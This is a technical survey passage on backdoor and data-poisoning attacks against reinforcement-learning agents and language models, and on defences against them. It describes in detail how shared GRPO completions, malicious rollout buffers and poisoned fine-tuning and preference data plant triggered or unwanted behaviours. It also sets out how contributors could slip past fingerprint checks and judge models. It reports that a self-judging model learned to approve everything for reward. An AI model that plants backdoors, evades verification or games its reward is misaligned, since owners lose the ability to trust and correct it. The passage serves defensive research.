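SleeperNets had worked every time on six simulated tasks, at poisoning rates of 0.5% or less. The paper attributes much of this gap to the uncontrolled laser readings, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. Moving from a simulator to a real camera also changes the lighting, the viewing angle and the apparent size of the patch. DGBA's main addition is a generator that produces many versions of the patch, so the policy learns to respond to all of them. DGBA's success rate fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, and to 56.7% without simulated changes in lighting and size.

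The first result shows that varying the patch helps, but this could help the policy cope with the camera as much as with the laser. Repeating the test with a policy that has no laser input would separate the two effects. If the older attacks still failed, the camera would be the more likely cause.

The comparison also gives DGBA an advantage that its stated assumptions rule out. According to the paper, the attacker can only add patches to a small share of the training images. But the published algorithm also updates the policy directly, using a loss that measures the distance between the policy's output and the target action. An attacker can't do this by altering images and would need control of the training code. SleeperNets and the other older attacks work without such an update. The 83.5% result is good evidence that a printed patch can set off a backdoor in a physical robot, but not that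 poisoned images alone can plant one.

### A library that poisons every new policy

Most owners import their rollout buffer from a library and seldom read its code. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, published by the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, describes TrojanentRL, an attack that uses a malicious version of this buffer. The buffer stores ordinary steps correctly. In a small share of steps, the observation contains a white patch in one corner, and the buffer changes the reward to favor the target action. The attack doesn't change the owner's training script, network or simulator.

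Training a new network from scratch doesn't remove a backdoor caused by a malicious buffer, although it normally removes any behaviour stored in the old weights. The buffer alters the new training data in the same way, so the new policy learns the backdoor too. Changing the network's design doesn't help either, because the buffer handles observations and rewards whatever network is used.

The paper concludes that TrojanentRL is completely robust against defences based on retraining or fine-tuning. This is true only if the owner reuses the same library. Retraining with a clean copy would produce a clean policy, so checking the software before retraining would help. The paper also argues for this claim but does not test it. It ran two published defences only against its other attack, which edits the weights after training.

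The test agents played six Atari games, with 80 million training steps each and poisoning rates between 0.020% and 0.025%. They learned with an actor-critic method other than PPO. The table shows how much less the agents scored in episodes with the trigger than in episodes without it.

| Game | TrojanentRL success | TrojDRL success | Loss of score with the trigger, TrojanentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
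| Pong | 97.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Breakout | 29.9% | 26.9% | 40.8% |
| Q\*bert | 31.3% | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Space Invaders | 23.5% | 26.8% | 77.9% |
| Seaquest | 96.7% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |

TrojanentRL's results are within four points of TrojDRL's on every game, which makes sense because both attacks alter observations and rewards in much the same way. The new part is that the attacker gets in through a library, which is easier to imagine than a break-in. But the backdoor worked poorly on three of the games, and on Breakout its success rate was barely above the 25% expected by chance.

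Even so, the trigger cut the score on those three games by 41% to 78%. The agents evidently played badly without reliably doing what the attacker wanted. Perhaps the training made them play worse in general when the patch was present, or perhaps the patch would disrupt any agent. Testing a clean agent with the same patch, as Kiourti and colleagues did for TrojDRL, would distinguish these explanations. Without the trigger, the Seaquest agent scored only 76% as much as a clean agent, so that backdoor would also be easier to notice.

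### Conflicting figures for TrojDRL

TrojDRL's 26.9% on Breakout is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Kiourti and colleagues reported at least 99% when they introduced the attack. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues measured 99.8% for a variant that should be weaker, because it leaves the agent's actions alone. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Kiourti and colleagues | Rathbun and colleagues, *SleeperNets* | *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* |
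|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL's success on Breakout | At least 99% | 99.8% | 26.9% |
| Learning method | Actor-critic without clipping | PPO | Not stated for TrojDRL |
| Poisoning rate | 0.025% | At most 0.03% | Not stated for TrojDRL |
| Trigger | 3-by-3 patch | 6-by-6 checkerboard in all four frames | White patch in a corner |
| How the trigger appears in tests | While the agent plays | Added to recorded episodes | While the agent plays |

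The testing method could explain part of the gap, because an agent tested during play has to act in the unfamiliar positions its triggered actions create. But Kiourti and colleagues also showed the patch during play, and their agents still took the target action almost every time.

The choice of reward setting matters little, because TrojDRL still reached 98.5% on Breakout under the setting that *SleeperNets* left out of its main comparison. The larger trigger may have made learning easier, although Kiourti and colleagues succeeded with the original 3-by-3 patch.

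A lower poisoning rate is a more likely explanation. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* follows the evaluation method of Cui and colleagues, who altered only about a tenth as many steps as Kiourti and colleagues. TrojDRL also did well on Pong and poorly on three other games in Cui and colleagues' test. If the new experiments used the same poisoning rate for TrojDRL, the low figures would be expected.

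That can't be the full explanation, though, because TrojanentRL did just as badly on Breakout at 0.025%. Kiourti and colleagues got nearly perfect results with the same rate, the same number of training steps and a similar learning method. Some difference in the code, the trigger or the choice of target action must be responsible.

Rathbun and colleagues' 2026 simulator paper lists success rates for TrojDRL of 98.5% on Breakout and 88.2% on Q\*bert. Both numbers and their standard deviations are identical to results in *SleeperNets* for the smaller of its two reward settings, even though the later paper describes a different setting, a higher poisoning rate and more training runs. The repeated figures are not independent support for the high success rates, and it is safest to count both sets as one experiment.

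The high figures still have better support because two research groups obtained them with different learning methods. The backdoor probably never formed in the experiment that reported 26.9%, since chance alone would give 25%, so that result is a poor guide to what TrojDRL can do. For the same reason, TrojanentRL's three-point lead on Breakout means little. Running the original TrojDRL code at several poisoning rates, with a single trigger and both testing methods, would show which of these differences matters.

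## Shared rollouts in language-model training

Outsiders can influence an agent's experience indirectly through simulators, opponents and libraries, but in some language-model training runs they produce it directly. Their machines generate the model's answers and send them to a trainer, which uses them to update the model.

### A group of answers instead of a critic

For a language model, the prompt is the first state and each token it generates is an action. When the answer is complete, a program compares it with the known solution or, if the answer is code, runs it against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

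PPO would need a critic to estimate the value of every unfinished answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call it the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models. The model writes a group of $G$ completions for the same prompt, and completion $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

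$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The mean replaces the critic as the baseline. Strictly, a baseline must not depend on the action, and this mean includes the completion's own reward. But $r_i - \mu$ is just $(G-1)/G$ times the gap between $r_i$ and the mean of the other rewards, so before the division by $\sigma$, the average step gets slightly shorter and keeps its direction.

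Take a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433$$

The correct completion has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

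### The same advantage for every token

Suppose the prompt asks how many parcels a robot delivers in three trips with four parcels each, and the correct completion is "Lovely weather today. 3 × 4 = 12, so the answer is 12." The update multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in the completion, including the remark about the weather, by the same advantage of 1.73.

Giving a whole completion a single advantage does little harm in ordinary training. If the model mentions the weather in a tenth of its correct answers and a tenth of its incorrect ones, the positive and negative advantages cancel on average. But someone who supplies completions can put the remark only in correct answers, so that it always has a positive advantage and the model learns it along with the arithmetic. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) identifies the single advantage per completion as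 the root of GRPO's vulnerability. A critic might not help much, because if it trained on the same answers, it would learn that the remark predicts a reward, and its value estimate would rise as soon as the remark appeared.

Unpoisoned data can have a milder form of the problem. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) examined the first 90% of the reasoning in answers from two open models. Some short answers were correct only because the model guessed after inconclusive reasoning, and training would reward all of it. Many wrong answers had been on the right track, and training would penalize them.

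### Answers from other people's machines

Writing the answers takes much of the computation in this kind of training, and the answers are only text, so sharing the work over the internet is practical. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way and let members of the public contribute. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer.

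Blagoev and colleagues distinguish horizontal training, in which every machine generates a few of the completions for each prompt, from vertical training, in which each machine chooses its own prompts and generates all the completions for them. In their experiments, each participant scored all incoming completions, so an attacker could not forge a reward. The attacker did not need to, because the poisoned completions contained the right answer. These completions would pass a reward-range check, and rerunning the checking program would give the same reward.

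The probability ratio doesn't expose them either. Blagoev and colleagues make one update per batch and compute both probabilities in the ratio with the learner's current model, so the ratio is 1 whoever wrote the text. The INTELLECT-2 trainer also computes the old probabilities itself, at the start of each training step.

A foreign token in a shared completion therefore keeps its full weight, unlike the false action in the delivery robot's buffer. The update also raises the logits of unlikely tokens the most. Before the division by the answer's length, an advantage of 1.73 raises a token's logit in proportion to $1.73 \times (1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. This product is 0.17 for a token with probability 0.9 and almost 1.73 for one with probability near 0.

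### Four planted behaviours

Blagoev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, some of which the model had to solve by writing a program. One participant in four was malicious and tried to teach the other three models an unwanted behaviour. The results are averages over five runs of 100 iterations:

| Behaviour | Where it appears | Result in the honest models | Probability check | Judging model |
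|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "Hail to the Thief" | Any maths answer | Almost 100% within about 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| An unneeded code library | Any program | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 makes 5 | Only where that calculation comes up | About 90% | Failed | Failed until about iteration 50 |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Any maths answer | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

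Whoever owns the library controls code that may later run on a user's computer. The 50% figure understates how often the models imported it, because Blagoev and colleagues counted a program as a failure if it imported the library but never used it, or if it called a function that the library lacks.

Three of the four behaviours are not backdoors by the definition used here, because they have no trigger. If a model puts the same odd phrase in every answer, anyone who reads one answer can see it. The false arithmetic does have a trigger, the calculation itself, and other sums should come out as before. But this backdoor is poorly hidden, because the calculation is common in ordinary use and the models' accuracy on test questions that involved it fell sharply. The four experiments show that shared completions can quickly change a model's behaviour in general. They are weaker evidence that shared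 completions can plant a hidden backdoor, because none of them used a secret trigger in the prompt.

The attacks became harder as the models improved, and most took longer to succeed on models of 3 billion parameters. This follows from the group formula. Suppose that three of the twelve completions in a group are poisoned and correct. If the nine honest completions are all wrong, each poisoned one has an advantage of 1.73. This falls to 0.58 if six of the nine are correct, and to zero if all nine are.

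The success of the attacks also depended on how the work was divided. When the malicious share was very small, the phrase attack failed in horizontal training, where malicious answers compete with honest ones in every group. The arithmetic attack remained almost as effective in vertical training because the attacker wrote whole groups. An owner can therefore make poisoning harder by splitting each group among several unrelated contributors and by starting from a model that already solves many of the problems.

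### Two defences and what they miss

Two simple precautions did little. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, barely slowed the phrase attack and made honest learning worse. The phrase and length attacks still worked when the correct answers were hidden from the participants, because a capable model can usually find the answer itself.

The first defence that Blagoev and colleagues propose checks the probability of each token. The honest models had chosen every token from the 50 most likely at that point, so the receiver runs the incoming text through its own model once and rejects the completion if any token falls outside that list. This takes little compute, but it requires all participants to have the same weights. The check stopped the phrase and the library but missed the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely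 tokens after "2 + 2 =", even for an honest model.

The second defence is a separate judging model with 14 billion parameters, which reads each completion and looks for errors or irrelevant material. If it objects, the reward becomes 0. In a separate test on individual completions, Blagoev and colleagues compared several judges. The honest completions were worked solutions from the maths dataset:

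| Judge | False arithmetic accepted | Planted phrase accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, criticism before verdict | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, criticism before verdict | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, criticism before verdict | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The chosen judge stopped about 98% of the false arithmetic and 96% of the planted phrases, but it also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. The largest judge accepted more than a third of the answers with the planted phrase, often with no mention that the phrase was irrelevant. Having the trained model judge incoming answers itself didn't work at all. It learned to approve everything because approval led to more reward.

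Even with a judge that stopped 98% of the false arithmetic, the behaviour still spread for about 50 iterations. GRPO's normalization may be part of the reason. If three completions in a group of twelve earn a reward, each has an advantage of 1.73, but if the judge rejects two of them, the remaining one's advantage rises to 3.32. The few poisoned answers that get through early in training, when honest ones are mostly wrong, can therefore have a large effect. Later, the rejected answers have negative advantages because they get a reward of 0 in groups where many honest answers earn 1. That would teach the model to avoid the false arithmetic, and the behaviour did fade.

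Both defences missed the needlessly long answers. The attacker had the trained model write many answers to each question and submitted the longest correct one. Because the model generated every token and the solution was sound, inspecting a single answer cannot reveal that the attacker selected it for its length. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task.

Reproducible computation would be a more general remedy. If all machines computed exactly the same numbers and the owner assigned the random seed for each answer, a validator could compute the answer the model should have written and reject any other. The owner has to assign the seed because a contributor who chose it could still select among answers. According to *HadAgent* (2026), the company Gensyn has introduced operations that give bit-for-bit identical results and a procedure for settling disputes. Blagoev and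 colleagues expect such a system to be a perfect defence when everyone has the same model, but they didn't test it. They also designed their attacks without either defence in mind, so the defences may stop a smaller share of attacks by someone who expects a check.

### Verification in open training runs

INTELLECT-2 checked contributors' work with TOPLOC, a scheme that predates the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, explain how it works:

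1. While the model writes, the contributor's software takes the 128 largest values in the network's last hidden layer, once every 32 tokens, and compresses them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes.
2. A validator runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which can be up to 100 times faster than writing it token by token.
3. The validator compares its own values with the fingerprint and allows for small differences, because graphics cards round numbers differently.

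In tests, the validator caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The scheme allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. At most 28 differed when the same model ran on different hardware and software, and at least 67 differed when the prompt was altered. Making the fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's contributors by about 1%.

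A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could generate the answer with a small model and use the large one only to compute the fingerprints. Text written by a person would also match if the large model processed it, so TOPLOC alone would not have stopped the planted phrase.

Jaghouar and colleagues added other checks. A validator examines the distribution of token probabilities, which has a second peak near zero when a smaller model wrote the text. A fixed rule assigns each contributor's prompts, which would have blocked the version of the arithmetic attack that Blagoev and colleagues used, because it relied on choosing suitable questions. Contributors who submit a bad file face a penalty and removal from the run.

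Validators check only a random sample of the submissions, but repeated cheating is still risky. If they checked one file in ten, for example, someone who submitted 20 detectably bad files would have a 12% chance of not being caught.

Most of these checks target contributors who want credit for less work. They would be less reliable against someone who does all the work and adds a few words, since a few unlikely tokens hardly change the distribution of token probabilities in a long answer. A token-by-token check would address this weakness with almost no extra computation, because the INTELLECT-2 trainer already recomputes every token's probability.

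Another check requires the reported rewards and advantages to fall within set limits. Like the range detector for Atari rewards, it can't catch a wrong answer that a contributor reports as correct, because the reward for a correct answer, 1, is within the limits. To catch this, the owner must rerun the checking program on a trusted machine.

INTELLECT-2 also had a length penalty, which was meant to let users set how long the model thinks but gave some protection against needlessly long answers. Each prompt stated a target length, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below it. An answer 1,000 tokens too long lost 0.3 in reward, so it would often score below a correct answer of the right length.

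Miahi and Belilovsky describe a similar 2026 system called grail, with anonymous contributors who write the rollouts, validators who check them and a central trainer. Its fingerprints cover every token instead of every 32nd, and are meant to exclude answers from outdated or modified models. Templar Research's *grail-v0* adds that validators must confirm a rollout is useful for training. But the fingerprints don't show who chose each token. The trainer also draws from a replay buffer, so a poisoned answer that passes the checks may influence several updates.

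Miahi and Belilovsky report that accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both a maths and a coding task during training on grail. Open participation evidently allows useful learning, but this result doesn't measure resistance to sabotage. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, has since moved to a second version of TOPLOC, which it used in *SYNTHETIC-2* to verify reasoning from volunteers' machines. That run produced a dataset and did not update a model.

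### Other entry points

Language-model training often uses data from strangers, though most of it doesn't accept completions from them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose the better of two responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and PPO then trains the language model to score well on it. A malicious annotator can reverse their choices wherever a trigger appears. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model.

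Training on verifiable rewards uses no such choices. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, therefore consider GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning when one trusted organization runs all the machines. GRPO can still be vulnerable to other kinds of poisoned data. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor in a model trained on verifiable rewards by poisoning only its training prompts, without changing the checking program.

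| Entry point | What the outsider supplies | What the owner can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | A choice between two responses | Whether other annotators agree | Influence over the learned reward |
| Prompts | Questions and their correct answers | The wording, and whether the answers are right | Influence over what the model has to do to earn a reward |
| Checking program | The rewards | The code, and the rewards from a trusted copy | Direct control of rewards |
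| Shared completions | The model's recorded actions | The prompt, the reward and each token's probability | Control of what the model appears to have written |

Shared completions look like the most dangerous of these entry points, because the attacker writes the text that the model learns from. They are also the easiest to test, since the owner can check them against the model that should have written them. Preferences can't be checked this way, because two honest annotators can disagree. The published poisoning rates don't settle which entry point is weakest, because one is a share of all participants (a quarter), another of the prompts (2%) and the third of the preference pairs (5%).

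### Poison at two stages

Before preference training, a language model usually learns from example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Sanderson and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. When they poisoned 2% of the examples in which the model should refuse, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time straight after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then reduced the success rate almost to zero, both with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

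Poisoning only the preference data also seemed harmless with PPO. The backdoor hardly ever worked when the fine-tuning data were clean, even with 5% of the preference pairs reversed. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages with the same trigger, the backdoor largely succeeded in the bigger models, but not in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

A likely explanation is that PPO can reinforce only what the model writes. If the model always refuses, a corrupted reward model has no harmful answers to reward. Poisoned fine-tuning makes such answers common enough for PPO to reinforce them. TrojDRL's stronger version avoided the same problem in Atari games by forcing the agent to take the target action.

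DPO doesn't depend on the model's own attempts, because each preference pair already contains both responses. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave the attack a 92.8% success rate. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs gave it a 100% success rate. Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes.

These results make a clean test after preference training less reassuring, because the backdoor may be inactive but still present, and later poisoned training can bring it back. An owner who adds a training stage should repeat the tests at the end and check the data for every stage. An extra stage of clean training can also help. When Sanderson and colleagues put clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO stage, the backdoor mostly did not return.

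The strong PPO result also depends on using the same trigger at both stages. When two independent attackers used different triggers, the first trigger had no measurable effect after PPO and the second had almost none. For an owner who uses PPO, one attacker who supplies both the example answers and the preference data is therefore a greater risk than two unconnected attackers.

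## Detecting and removing backdoors

Defenders can check that rewards fall within the expected range, recompute action probabilities and test shared completions before the policy learns from the data. Someone who downloads a finished robot policy doesn't have its training data, so their options depend on whether they have a trigger-free environment, the policy's weights or a simulator. Owners who train their own agents can also make the learning process and its software harder to corrupt.

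### Learning what normal looks like

Some owners can run a suspect policy where no attacker can place a trigger, such as on a private test track. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, use such runs to clean the agent's observations. Their method records the states the agent visits and finds the directions in which those states vary most, which together form a "safe subspace". At deployment, the method projects each observation onto this subspace, discarding everything outside it, and gives the result to the policy.

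In one test, an agent played the Atari game Boxing from 32 bytes of the simulator's memory instead of a picture. One byte was always zero in normal play, and the trigger set it to 255. Normal states never vary in that direction, so projection returns the byte to zero.

Write $E$ for the safe subspace, $s$ for a normal state and $f$ for whatever the attacker adds. If $f$ is at right angles to $E$, projection removes it completely:

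$$\text{Proj}_E(s + f) = \text{Proj}_E(s)$$

The cleaned policy then acts the same with and without the trigger. It can still lose return, because projection also removes some genuine information and because the owner has to estimate $E$ from a limited sample. Bharti and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cleaned policy's return falls short of the optimal one by at most

$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d} \sigma_i^2} \; + \; \varepsilon$$

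Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of normal states along direction $i$, and the method keeps the $d$ directions with the largest variance. $L$ limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes. The first term is the loss caused by discarding information, and more data does not reduce it. The second term, $\varepsilon$, is the estimation error. For an observation of $D$ numbers, the required number of samples grows as $D/((1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2)$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many samples.

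The bound is loose. Rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no policy's return can exceed 100. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is then 10,000, and the bound is informative only if $L$ times the square root is below 0.01.

The proof also requires that the trigger lie outside the safe subspace, which is not always true. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tried the method on Breakout with a trigger that resembled ordinary parts of the game. Projection left the trigger in place, and the agent's score hardly improved, however many samples or directions they used. The method also took several days to run, longer than training the agent. The computation it needs grows with the cube of $D$, which is 28,224 for a stack of four Atari frames.

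Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of a backdoor in a network's activations, which are the outputs of its individual neurons. They trained a PPO agent with a backdoor to cross a grid while avoiding lava. Although the trigger looked like part of the grid, the activations when it was present differed measurably from those when the agent saw its goal. They then trained nine simple classifiers on the activations of 64 neurons in 10,000 episodes without triggers, so the classifiers learned only what normal activity looks like. The detection rate reached 92% of episodes with a trigger, with false alarms in 3% of the others.

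If one episode in a thousand contains a trigger, a thousand episodes would produce about one correct alarm and 30 false ones. That many false alarms is tolerable if the robot only slows down after each alarm, but not if an engineer has to respond to every one. The figures also come from a single small task, and the best of nine classifiers may do worse on a new trigger.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) needs no access to the neurons. It collects 20,000 clean episodes and fits a Gaussian process that predicts an episode's reward from its states and actions. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Here the uncertainty is low near the combinations of state and action in the clean episodes and grows with distance from them, so an unusual action in an unusual state stands out. The model needs whole episodes, so to judge each step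 as it happens, PolicyGuard completes the current episode with endings from recorded ones and averages the results.

Guo and Huang measure detection with AUROC, the probability that a random triggered step gets a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 for triggers in the observation and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's moves. Against Q-Incept, it scored 0.843 on Pong and 0.864 on Breakout. In that test it caught 75% to 80% of triggered steps and flagged about 10% of normal ones. At that rate, it would raise a false alarm about once a second on a robot that acts ten times a second.

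Every method in this group depends on the clean runs resembling the place where the agent will work. A new building or a dirty camera lens produces unfamiliar observations, just as a backdoor trigger does. When Guo and Huang added random noise to the agent's states, PolicyGuard's performance dropped sharply above a certain noise level.

### Recovering the trigger from the network

An owner who has the weights could simply continue training in a clean environment. This seldom removes a backdoor, because the trigger never appears there and so nothing teaches the agent to respond to it differently. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, recover the trigger first and use it in the retraining. Their method needs the policy, its critic and a clean environment:

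1. Search for a small, compact change to the observation that leads the agent to actions the critic rates highly. Poisoned training taught the critic to expect high returns when the trigger is present, so this search tends to find the trigger or something similar.
2. Add the change to the clean environment and measure the real rewards. A recovered trigger makes a backdoored agent fail, while a similar search on a clean agent finds changes that do little harm or even help. BIRD flags the policy if its reward falls by at least 90% of the largest possible difference in the task.
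3. Reset the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. Then retrain the network with PPO on the real rewards, with the trigger present some of the time. A limit on the KL divergence keeps the agent's ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

Chen and colleagues compared BIRD with ordinary fine-tuning and with projection onto the safe subspace. The table shows average scores for five agents that TrojDRL had backdoored:

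| Game | Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Projection | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Absent | 298 | 317 | 142 | 320 |
| Breakout | Present | 8 | 11 | 140 | 269 |
| Q\*bert | Absent | 13,488 | 13,151 | 4,941 | 13,389 |
| Q\*bert | Present | 150 | 173 | 6,180 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | Absent | 1,719 | 1,785 | 932 | 1,741 |
| Seaquest | Present | 146 | 159 | 853 | 1,686 |

Fine-tuning left the backdoors almost untouched. Projection weakened them but also reduced the agents' normal scores by about half or more. BIRD restored the triggered scores to between 90% and 98% of normal.

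Resetting the neurons matters because the recovered trigger is rarely an exact copy of the real one. Retraining on an imperfect copy teaches the agent to ignore the copy, but the real trigger may still work. The two triggers tend to activate many of the same neurons, so resetting those neurons weakens the agent's response to both. In a cooperative combat game, repaired teams won 90.7% of games with the real trigger present, compared with 6.7% for teams repaired without the reset.

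BIRD's detection step was less consistent. Chen and colleagues tested it on five backdoored and five clean agents in each task, using the F1 score, which combines the share of backdoored agents it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. It scored 1.0 in the combat game and 0.909 on Q\*bert. In a two-player game where one humanoid robot tries to get past another, it scored 0.667, the same as a detector that flagged all ten agents would.

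The method relies on a critic from the same supplier as the agent, and it works only if poisoning left a clear mark in that critic. The 90% threshold assumes that the agent was well trained and that the trigger ruins its performance. An owner can lower the threshold to catch less damaging backdoors, but will then flag more clean agents.

### Working from a poisoned environment

A clean environment can be hard to get. For a self-driving car, it would mean a tamper-proof simulator of real roads and traffic. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from recordings of the agent in operation, some of which may contain the trigger.

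SHINE fits a model to predict each episode's total reward and uses it to find the steps that mattered most to the prediction. In failed episodes, the trigger was probably present at those steps. At each one, SHINE hides as much of the observation as it can without changing the agent's action, and the part that has to stay visible is probably the trigger. SHINE then adds this recovered trigger to the environment and retrains the agent there with PPO.

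Yuan and colleagues use the theory behind TRPO to prove that retraining with their objective cannot lower the agent's return in the poisoned environment. They also prove that the agent's return in the clean environment changes by at most a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies. That constant may be large. If it were 277, as in the earlier junction example, a divergence of 0.001 would allow the return to change by 0.28. The improvement in the poisoned environment depends on the recovered trigger being close to the real one.

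SHINE can recover only a trigger that appears in the recordings, so it is more useful after an attack has begun than as a test before deployment. It also assumes a single backdoor and, for visual triggers, a fixed shape and position.

Later evidence on SHINE is mixed. Guo and Huang measured an average AUROC of 0.819 for triggers in the observation and 0.796 for triggers in an opponent's moves. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) could not reach the published performance with SHINE's official code for Atari games, even after exchanging emails with its first author about the settings.

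### Searching for a sudden failure

Searching images for a patch can't find a trigger that consists of an opponent's moves. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead searches for the failure that follows such a trigger. It freezes the suspect agent and uses PPO to train an opponent whose reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The opponent acts for 10 to 40 steps, depending on the game, and then does nothing for about 50 more. If the agent falls over while the opponent is idle, the opponent's earlier moves were probably a trigger.

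The waiting period is necessary because a triggered robot doesn't fall at once. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the loss of reward became clear only after about 40 steps. A single search can also fail because a backdoor may respond only in some starting positions. PolicyCleanse therefore repeats the search with many random seeds, which set the starting conditions.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of robot and game. The search found no triggers in clean agents. In backdoored agents, a search from a single seed had a success rate as low as 11.6% for four-legged "ants" and 36.6% for humanoids, but repeated searches identified every backdoored agent. At a success rate of 11.6%, an owner would need 19 independent seeds for a 90% chance of at least one success.

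PolicyCleanse repairs an agent by replacing its bad actions in the triggered episodes with better ones and training it to imitate the corrected episodes along with normal games. This retraining requires access to the agent's weights, while the search for triggers only requires playing against the agent and observing the rewards.

Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind many game-playing programs. The method builds a tree of possible opponent moves, simulates the agent's responses and spends more effort on the branches that hurt the agent most. For continuous moves, such as the force on a joint, it sometimes samples at random and sometimes near the most damaging move found so far. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods, with 1,000 episodes for each search. The table shows the share of searches that found a trigger:

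| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Race between humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, less responsive backdoor | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, rarely responsive backdoor | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse in the ant race, which suggests that these backdoors are easy to set off by accident. Plan2Cleanse's advantage was greatest for the backdoor that rarely responded, although it still missed that backdoor a quarter of the time. Like PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents. No search of this kind can try every sequence of moves, so a failed search does not prove that an agent is clean.

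Plan2Cleanse can also protect an agent while it is running, without changing its weights. When an opponent's move is close to a known trigger, the method simulates several alternatives to the agent's planned action and substitutes the best one. In the humanoid race, this raised the agent's win rate against the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably came from planning ahead in general. In the ant race, retraining with PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared to 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

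Each substitution in these races takes about 2,000 simulated steps. On the mobile network, where 50 steps are enough, a substitution took 26 milliseconds on average. A robot with a complicated simulator might not be able to plan fast enough.

On Pong and Breakout, Plan2Cleanse protected agents about as well as projection and BIRD did. Projection lowered the Breakout agent's normal score by only 6% in this test, compared with about half in the BIRD test. Oddly, projection's scores are the same with and without the trigger, including their standard deviations, and so are BIRD's. This could happen with projection if it removed the trigger completely and the runs with and without the trigger used the same random seeds. It is harder to explain for BIRD, because its agent still sees the trigger.

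Both search methods can find only the harm that the owner measures. If a trigger made the delivery robot leave a door unlocked on its way to the loading bay, the robot's reward would stay the same. Plan2Cleanse lets the owner score other outcomes, but the owner must think of them in advance. Both methods also need an environment that shows the true consequences of the agent's actions. A malicious simulator like the one in the Daze attack could hide those consequences, so the owner should run the search in a different simulator from the one used to train the agent.

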